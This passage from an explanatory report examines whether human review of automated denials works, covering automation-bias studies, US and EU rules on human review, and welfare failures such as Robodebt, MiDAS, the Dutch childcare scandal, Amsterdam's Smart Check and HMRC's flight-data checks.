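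Cigna, which has also had to defend the process in court, describes it as simple code matching without AI or algorithms. It says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. The check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill patients for refused claims. A doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim. Cigna also maintains that its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match.

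RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* adds that such code rules are common, including in Medicare, and that ProPublica did not report which diagnosis the doctor in its main example had submitted. In that example, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. The test had confirmed a deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal because the patient had no earlier record of one. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

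If the code list is nearly always right, quick sign-offs by reviewers do little harm. Neither side has published the share of refused claims that met the policy, which would settle the question. The 94 percent figure covers only claims Cigna paid.

In principle, PxDx can only approve claims, and a doctor decides every denial. If the former employees are right, it worked in practice like a system in which humans review only appeals. Cigna estimated that 5 percent of patients would appeal. If the wrongly refused patients in the worked example appealed at that rate and won every appeal, 190 of the 200 would still not get their money.

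### How people respond to wrong advice

Giving reviewers more time would not solve the whole problem, because people also tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Researchers call this automation bias.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how a simulated chatbot's suggestions affected the answers of 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food-aid rules. A control group worked alone, and the others saw the chatbot's suggested answer to every question. The researchers set the chatbot's accuracy at levels between 53 and 100 percent.

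Caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots got 76 percent of the questions right, compared with 49 percent for the control group. But on the questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 38 percent without advice to 18.5 percent with the wrong advice. The drop was largest on easy questions, from 75 to about 30 percent. Caseworkers' ratings of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy. They also rejected good advice, getting only 65 percent of the hardest questions right even with a chatbot that was always correct.

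A reviewer who caught 18.5 percent of the wrong denials in the worked example would miss the other 163. This is only a rough guide because choosing among four or five answers is harder than accepting or rejecting a denial, and these caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide their cases.

Training does not seem to remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for those who received unaltered advice.

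Experience helps more, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 and 20 percent correctly. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Reviewers may come to trust an accurate system in the same way without any effort by the deployer, and may then be least alert when it makes a rare mistake.

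The effort it takes to disagree with the system also affects reviewers' decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. An insurer that lets reviewers confirm a denial with one click but requires a written justification to reverse it should expect fewer reversals, even if its policy calls for independent judgment.

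Reviewers could be asked to reach their own view before they see the software's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts did this when estimating how much of a tissue sample was tumour. After seeing the software's answer, they switched from a correct answer to its wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 percent), and from a wrong answer to a correct one in 29. Time pressure did not change how often they switched to a wrong answer, but it made their errors larger. The effect is milder than in the worked example, but these experts looked at every case, and a reviewer with a quota may not.

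### Sending a case to a person without a recommendation

Another remedy is to have the software withhold its predictions on cases it is likely to get wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 US clinicians, who decided how to treat hospital patients with breathing failure. The condition has three common causes, which can occur together, and the software predicted each one separately. For some clinicians, it hid its wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to them.

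| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its normal level but did not help the patients who went untreated. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, though all of them had confirmed that it did not mean this. In an exploratory comparison, clinicians who had used such tools before hardly showed the effect.

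An insurance reviewer could make the same inference. If software approves the easy cases, she knows that every file she receives is one it would not approve, and she may read it more sceptically than she would have without the software. The insurer could weaken that signal by mixing in some files that the software would have approved.

### When review helped

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. An insurer's doctor is an expert doing her real job, but if the insurer judges her only on speed, she may have little more reason to be careful than an online worker paid by the task.

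The best evidence in favour of human review comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a field trial with 4,681 cases. Teams of social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and for a random set of families they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children in those families, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

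The teams sometimes departed from the score. They investigated more of the children who were in real danger, and they did best on complicated cases. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score also did better than the algorithm would have alone, but legal and practical constraints prevented the researchers from testing an algorithm-only group.

These teams worked under much better conditions than a doctor with a batch of denials. About five people discussed each report, and they had details from the caller that the algorithm lacked. The score was only information, so no one had to overturn a recommendation to disagree with it. An insurer could copy some of this by having reviewers call the patient's doctor and look at the relevant evidence without seeing a proposed ruling.

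Workers can also ignore a tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* found that caseworkers seldom changed a decision to fit the score. When their decisions differed from the score, they said the algorithm relied too heavily on a family's history and did not account for its present situation. Reviewers like these would not pass on the software's errors, but the agency would also gain little from the software's correct answers.

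### What US law requires of the reviewer

Medicare Advantage insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024, CMS told insurers that software could assist with these decisions, but that a predicted length of stay could not by itself justify ending a patient's care. These requirements specify what a reviewer must consider, but don't limit how often the reviewer may be wrong. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes federal guidance on insurers' use of AI as relatively sparse.

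States have gone further. California's SB 1120 became law in September 2024. According to Holland & Knight, it requires a qualified health professional to review medical necessity decisions, so that insurers do not leave them solely to automated systems. Several states followed in 2025. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven more in 2026: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. Some of these laws take effect only in 2027, and Illinois's only in 2028.

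State laws differ in how much human review they require. Under Nebraska's law, an AI-based algorithm "shall not be the sole basis" of a denial, according to Becker's *How states are regulating AI in health insurance coverage*. An insurer could argue that even a doctor's quick signature is a second basis. Arizona's law requires a health care provider to review the case independently before the insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Oklahoma considered a bill that would have required human review but not necessarily independent human judgment, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

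A bill in Congress is stricter than any of these. According to Skeete's summary in *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, it would require a licensed professional to evaluate the patient independently and forbid insurers from presuming that an AI system's output is valid.

The laws also differ in which software they cover. Nebraska's rule covers AI-based algorithms, and Cigna maintains that PxDx is not AI, so a fixed list of codes might fall outside the rule. California's law also covers other algorithms and software tools. The type of software makes no difference to a patient whose denial a doctor signed without reading.

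Many workers fall outside state rules. Large employers often pay their staff's medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. Federal law usually shields such plans from state insurance laws, as Becker's *Federal vs. state AI rules* notes, but it requires a "full and fair" review of claims.

The state laws may not last in their present form either. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that such an order cannot override state law by itself. Congress could, and KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that the administration has since recommended that Congress override many state AI laws. A state law that required a doctor to decide every denial, whether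 or not software was used, would probably be safer from these federal efforts than one aimed at AI.

### The European Union and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. It could meet that duty by having human reviewers see only the contested cases.

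For years a company could hope to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

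On this reasoning, a vendor in Europe that scored insurance claims could be making the decision, even if a doctor at the insurer signed every denial. The court did not say how much reliance on the score is enough. A regulator would need to know how often reviewers depart from the score.

### Testing the reviewer

A rule that a person must make the decision does not limit the number of errors. In the worked example, a person signs every denial, so the rule is met whether 80 or 200 of them are wrong.

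*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) judges whether oversight is real by how often reviewers reject the system's recommendations. A low rate is a useful warning sign, because a reviewer who agrees with tens of thousands of denials in a row is probably not reading them. But the rate does not show whether reviewers reject the right recommendations. If one in five denials is wrong, a reviewer who reverses 100 at random would approve about 20 eligible people and 80 ineligible ones, while another with the same rejection rate might approve 60 eligible people and 40 ineligible ones. A low rate may also be appropriate if the software is very accurate.

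A deployer could measure how often reviewers catch wrongful denials by planting cases with known answers. Independent clinicians would choose old files in which the patient clearly qualified, and the deployer would put them in the reviewers' queue as proposed denials. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays. With 200 planted files, a measured catch rate of 30 percent would be accurate to within about six percentage points. The test should also include patients who did not qualify, since a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by approving everyone.

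Some new state laws come close to requiring this. Maryland requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used AI or other software in their denials, according to the AMA, the largest association of US doctors. Colorado's law requires periodic accuracy audits of AI used in these reviews, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*. Auditing only the software would miss what happens after it makes a recommendation, so Colorado's regulators would learn more if insurers also had to test the people who sign the denials.

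## What went wrong in automated welfare decisions

Most of the software described so far is used to decide new requests, but the best-documented failures come from welfare agencies that used software to check benefits they had already paid. When an agency wrongly decides that someone didn't qualify for past benefits, it makes a false denial after the fact, and the claimant has to repay money she has probably spent.

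### Robodebt

Australia pays benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the claimant earned in that fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services ran a debt recovery scheme known as Robodebt. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the department took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what she had reported at the time. If the figures suggested an overpayment, she had to explain the difference. If she did not, the department decided that she owed it money, which it could take from later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

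Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. Anna earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Ben claims for 13 fortnights while secretly earning $2,000 in each, and neither works nor claims for the rest of the year.

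| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Benefit due on real income | $7,800 | $0 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | $2,600 | $2,600 |
| Real debt | $0 | $7,800 |
| Debt found by averaging | $5,200 | $5,200 |

An annual total does not show when either of them worked, so the method produces the same debt for both. Anna is billed for $5,200 that she does not owe, and Ben keeps $2,600 that he should repay. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Professor Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for a later public inquiry, warned about averaging in 2017. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt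 debts* quotes his reaction at the time: "they can't possibly have done that".

Ordinarily, a creditor has to prove a debt. Robodebt in effect reversed that burden, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department's letters did not explain how it had calculated the debt, and for some periods they gave no phone number. Claimants had to find payslips and bank statements themselves, some of them years old because the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year.

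In total, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Although the government had no legal basis for these claims, some of the people did owe money. The settlement has a category for people whose debt, when staff recalculated it without averaging, was at least as much as they had repaid.

Officials had warnings from the start. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Ministers learned from a briefing in February 2015 that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way income was assessed would not change. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years,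 mostly through this scheme.

Claimants who challenged averaged debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal won many times, but the department continued the scheme. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality became apparent. The scheme ended only in November 2019, the month claimants' lawyers filed a class action.

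The government paid most of the refunds in late 2020. A settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million, which Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* describes as similar to interest on the money people had repaid. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants used them to try to reopen the case, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

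In June 2026 the court approved a new settlement of up to A$475 million in compensation. People who paid more than they owed can take A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Those who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they had paid, must show some loss to receive A$1,000. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. People can also claim if a Robodebt helped to cause the death of someone close to them and the death left them with a psychiatric illness. About 125,000 people have registered, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The government expects to make the first payments before the end of 2026, and the court heard that the last should follow by July 2028.

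Few individuals have faced consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that one of them, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled social services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that the other, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 during the Ombudsman's investigation of the scheme.

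According to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'*, the commission did not think the admissible evidence could prove that either of them had committed a crime. It cleared Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, of corruption. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the advice about changing the law had disappeared. Both findings can be right, since a minister can fail in his duty without being corrupt.

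### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settles the exact amount later. From 2013, it looked for errors using a machine learning model that gave applications a risk score based on past cases, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials received no explanation for a high score. The model also took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the country's data protection authority ruled that this was discriminatory and unlawful.

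The score only selected a family for a check. The outcome then depended on how the tax authority read the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority treated them as entitled to nothing.

Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,000. If the parents could prove only €1,500 of their €2,000 share, about 4 percent of the cost was in doubt. A proportionate rule would have reclaimed about €420, but the tax authority would have reclaimed all €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law for years, until it rejected it in October 2019.

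Officials added to the harm in ways unrelated to the score. When they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped payments to all of its customers. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised one such operation, which involved 232 families. Officials also labelled many parents deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, and so denied them an ordinary repayment plan.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. A lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament worked persistently to bring the affair to light. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found fault with the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). The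 government resigned the next month, having promised at least €30,000 to each parent recognised as a victim.

The risk score helps to explain which families suffered, and the law and its application explain most of how severely they suffered. If officials had picked families at random instead of using the score, the repayment rule would still have ruined those with a missing receipt, though the victims would have been a more representative group of parents. If officials had used the score with a proportionate repayment rule, the checks would still have discriminated, but many of the bills would have been a few hundred euros.

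### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency also used averaging, and its system went further than Robodebt by accusing people of fraud. The state owed the federal government $3.8 billion for unemployment pay after the 2008 recession, and its auditor had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. From October 2013, the agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to compare claims with employers' quarterly wage reports.

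Employers were supposed to list earnings week by week. If an employer did not, MiDAS spread the quarter's pay evenly across all 13 weeks, according to a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. A person who worked for six weeks, lost her job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned wages while unemployed.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire with ten days to reply. Certain answers, or a failure to reply, led automatically to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). A finding of fraud should mean that someone lied on purpose, and an unanswered questionnaire is poor evidence of that because the claimant may not have seen it. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), Teddy Broe said the agency had sent its notices to an online account he no longer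 used because his benefits had ended. By the time he appealed, he faced a bill of more than $8,000.

Replying did not always help either. Grant Bauserman, another claimant in the case, protested a $19,910 demand on time. The agency took his tax refund anyway and withdrew its accusation three months later. Other people lost wages, cars or homes. When claimants' lawyers asked for the evidence behind the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could supply any, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

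Under pressure from the courts and a member of Congress, the agency reviewed its findings. It first reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The full review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. Published accounts put the share reversed at either 85 percent or nearly 70 percent. Robert Charette's *IEEE Spectrum* article, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), gives separate figures that explain both percentages.

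| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | About 70% |

These shares do not show how many of the state's honest claimants MiDAS accused, or how much fraud it missed. They also do not prove that staff halved the errors, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. But even with staff involved, more than two in five findings of fraud were wrong, which fits the evidence on automation bias.

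The agency had a financial reason not to examine MiDAS's decisions too closely. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. Observers linked the increase to MiDAS, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M*.

In 2017 the agency said it would refund $20.8 million it had wrongly taken, but the refunds did not compensate people who had lost a home or gone bankrupt. The state argued that people could not sue it for such damages. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could, because they had no other adequate remedy for the alleged violation of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement three months later, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024. It covers about 3,200 people, who their lawyer says will receive more than they lost (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan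 judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*). Carr puts the number of people falsely accused at about 40,000, so the great majority got no share of the settlement.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators. More than half of those investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to make that decision, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

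The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model, an enforcement worker would check whether a flag made sense, a colleague would then investigate, and a third employee would make the final decision.

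City officials also chose the measure of fairness. They wanted applicants from different groups to face the same risk of a wrongful investigation, a sensible priority for a city worried about harassing innocent people. The city council had no vote on this choice, and its members learned of the project only in the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

The city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The designers dropped some inputs, including age, in response to the council's comments. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate and affected citizens' fundamental rights. The project's manager thought the members were too emotional about the benefits system ever to approve.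 But their objection did not depend on emotion, and a more accurate model would not have answered it.

In the city's May 2022 test, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, even though nationality was not an input. To correct this, the designers gave less weight to training cases in which a non-Western applicant had made a serious error, and more weight to similar cases involving Western applicants. Elkan showed that changing the weights can act like moving a threshold. This model could reflect the new weights only through its 15 permitted inputs, so the reweighting probably also changed the scores of anyone who resembled the reweighted cases on those inputs.

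In tests, the reweighted model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally. The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through it in a pilot from April to July 2023, while caseworkers reviewed the same files.

| | Groups more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch nationals, women |
| First model | Non-Dutch nationals, men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | No difference by Dutch nationality |
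| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals, women |

*The Limits of Ethical AI*, an audit by Lighthouse Reports and its partners, found that the pilot also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look.

The published accounts do not establish why the bias changed direction. The reweighting may have gone too far, or new applicants may have differed from the people investigated in the past. With only 1,600 applications, chance could also explain part of the difference between groups. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that he could hardly have justified a biased algorithm. By then the city had spent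 an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

Stopping Smart Check prevented harm on a larger scale but did not remove the bias, because the work went back to caseworkers, whose mistakes had fallen more heavily on the same groups as the model's. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed the project, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Smart Check was designed to prevent false approvals and unnecessary investigations, and it could not find people the city had failed to help.

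### Why equal error rates conflict

Amsterdam could have met its fairness goal and still treated groups unequally by another measure. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 200 applications in group A and 100 in group B contain serious errors. At first, the model wrongly flags 20 percent of the correct applications in group A and 10 percent in group B. The city then raises the score that triggers an investigation for group A until the two rates match.

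| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct applications flagged | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Serious errors missed | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 50% | 40% | 60% |

The change spares 80 innocent people in group A, but the model now misses twice as many serious errors there. The gap between the groups in the share of flags that are wrong has also widened, to 60 percent in group B against 40 percent in group A, so an investigator has good reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the applicant's group.

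This is not a fault in the example. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that three error rates are tied together. Let b be the share of a group's applications that contain serious errors, w the share of flags that are wrong and m the share of serious errors that the model misses. The share of correct applications that it flags is then

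b/(1 − b) × w/(1 − w) × (1 − m).

For group A after the change, this is 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.6, or 10 percent. If b differs between two groups, a model that makes mistakes cannot keep each of the three error rates equal across them, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most. The value of b is also uncertain, because an agency learns about errors mainly from the people it chose to investigate.

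### Child benefit and flight records in the UK

The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), recently ran a careful pilot of a check on Child Benefit claims but was careless when it launched theChild Benefit check in full. HMRC pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the country. It suspected that some had moved abroad without reporting it, so it matched its records with flight data held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the official account.

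HMRC knew that the flight data could not prove where someone lived. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and removed people who still had a UK job. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them for evidence. It concluded that 61 percent were ineligible.

For the full launch in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff, who lacked the experience to judge payroll records, so it dropped the initial payroll check. The Home Office's search also covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only afterwards. By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

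The data recorded an intention to fly, so they included people who had never boarded. One family had missed its flight because a child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The data also showed no return for people who flew out and came home by ferry or train, or for residents of Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border.

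Claimants had a month to prove that they lived in the UK, using return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary of their medical records. Travellers to most of Europe received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC told auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff made each decision to suspend. But a staff decision is little evidence that anyone looked closely at the case, and the same is true when an insurer's doctor signs a denial.

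The Detail and the Guardian exposed the problem in the autumn of 2025, and a parliamentary committee took it up. HMRC apologised, checked payroll records after all and let people confirm their eligibility by phone. By April 2026 it had found 59 percent of the claimants eligible and 38 percent ineligible, with the rest unresolved.

The 38 percent may include eligible families who never saw the letter or gave up, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply. Some of the 59 percent may not have qualified, because confirming eligibility by phone was easier than sending documents.

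Even so, the results show how much the dropped check mattered to the decision to suspend payments before asking questions. In the pilot, 61 percent of people were ineligible and 39 percent were eligible, so by the cost formula, suspending everyone made sense if a wrongful suspension was less than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful payment. With 38 percent ineligible and 59 percent eligible, a wrongful suspension would have to be less than two-thirds as bad, which is hard to defend when the payment goes towards raising children.

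HMRC restored and backdated the payments of families it found eligible, but by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. It estimates that the launch saved £60 million. It restarted the scheme in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It has restored the payroll check and now gives claimants a month to reply before suspending payments.

### What the cases share, and the part AI played

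In the schemes that did the most damage, each agency treated a reason to investigate as proof that a person had broken the rules, and left the claimant to disprove it. An averaged income, a missing receipt or an unused plane ticket may justify a closer look, but none of them shows that someone broke the rules.

The effect of that burden depends on how many people fail to reply. Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 people, of whom 600 owe nothing and 400 were overpaid. Three in ten of each group do not reply, and the agency judges every reply correctly.

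| | Silence counts as a debt | Silence counts as no debt |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly billed | 180 | 0 |
| Overpaid people who keep the money | 0 | 120 |

The agency makes 180 false accusations even though it judges every reply correctly. The alternative has a drawback too, which would grow if overpaid people learned that they could ignore the letter. This is a fair argument for asking claimants to cooperate, especially about facts only they know. The argument is much weaker when the agency can get the evidence from an employer or its own payroll records, and weaker still when it asks for papers from years ago.

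These agencies also had better figures on the money they saved than on the people they harmed. HMRC tracked losses prevented but had no direct measure of claimants' experience, and the US food-aid penalties similarly leave out wrongful refusals. So a scheme could look successful for months or years while its mistakes accumulated.

AI was not the main cause of these failures. Robodebt's central error was simple division, and a clerk with a calculator would have produced the same false debts. MiDAS followed rules written by people, and HMRC matched two sets of records. The Dutch model made the selection of families discriminatory, but the repayment rule did not come from the model. Smart Check was the most carefully built of these systems and did the least documented harm, largely because the city tested it and was willing to stop it.

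Automation mattered because it let the agency accuse people of owing debts with much less work, while claimants had as much work as before, or more. A clerk who had to investigate each debt could not have produced hundreds of thousands of them, and might have noticed that the people on the phone were telling the truth. A more capable AI system would have the same effect as the earlier software if its deployer gave it the same rule.

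A small test could have caught the worst errors. If Michigan had asked experienced staff to check 100 random fraud findings before it sent any letters, they would probably have found about 70 wrong. An agency also has to repeat the test whenever it changes the process, which HMRC did not do when it dropped the payroll check.

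## Estimating wrongful denials from appeal data

Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed all of its fraud findings and learned how often they were wrong. Health insurers' denials are seldom reviewed unless someone appeals. Most public estimates of wrongful denials therefore start from the overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that a reviewer reverses in whole or in part.

In June 2024, insurers reversed 97 percent of the appealed nursing-facility denials that the contractor naviHealth had issued. The data are consistent with a very large number of wrongful denials, but they don't support the common reading of that figure as an error rate. In *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes and other providers of care for older people, took the figure as a sign that contractors' AI tools get decisions wrong about that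 often.

### The range that the figures allow

The naviHealth figure comes from the June 2026 report by HHS OIG, which covered requests that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers received for nursing-facility admission. Together the insurers denied 12 percent of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials. The table applies these rates to 10,000 requests.

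| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Approved | 8,800 |
| Denied, and nobody appealed | 984 |
| Denied, then reversed on appeal | 205 |
| Denied, then upheld on appeal | 11 |

If every reversal corrected an error and every denial the insurers upheld on appeal was right, at least 205 of the 1,200 denials were wrong, or 17 percent. If all 984 unappealed denials were also wrong, the total would be 1,189, or 99 percent.

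The same calculation works for any insurer. If a is the appeal rate and o is the overturn rate, the share of denials that were wrong lies between

a × o and 1 − a × (1 − o).

The gap between the two ends is 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed, which here is 82 percentage points. A higher overturn rate raises both ends equally, so it doesn't narrow the gap.

These figures imply an error rate of 95 percent only if the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Other assumptions give very different rates.

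| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials, of 1,200 | Share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 205 | 17% |
| 25% | 451 | 38% |
| 50% | 697 | 58% |
| 95% | 1,140 | 95% |
| 100% | 1,189 | 99% |

The false-denial rate would be much lower in every row, because its denominator also includes the eligible patients whom insurers approved. If all 8,800 approvals were correct, the insurers wrongly denied between 2 and 12 percent of eligible patients.

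### Why appealed denials are not typical

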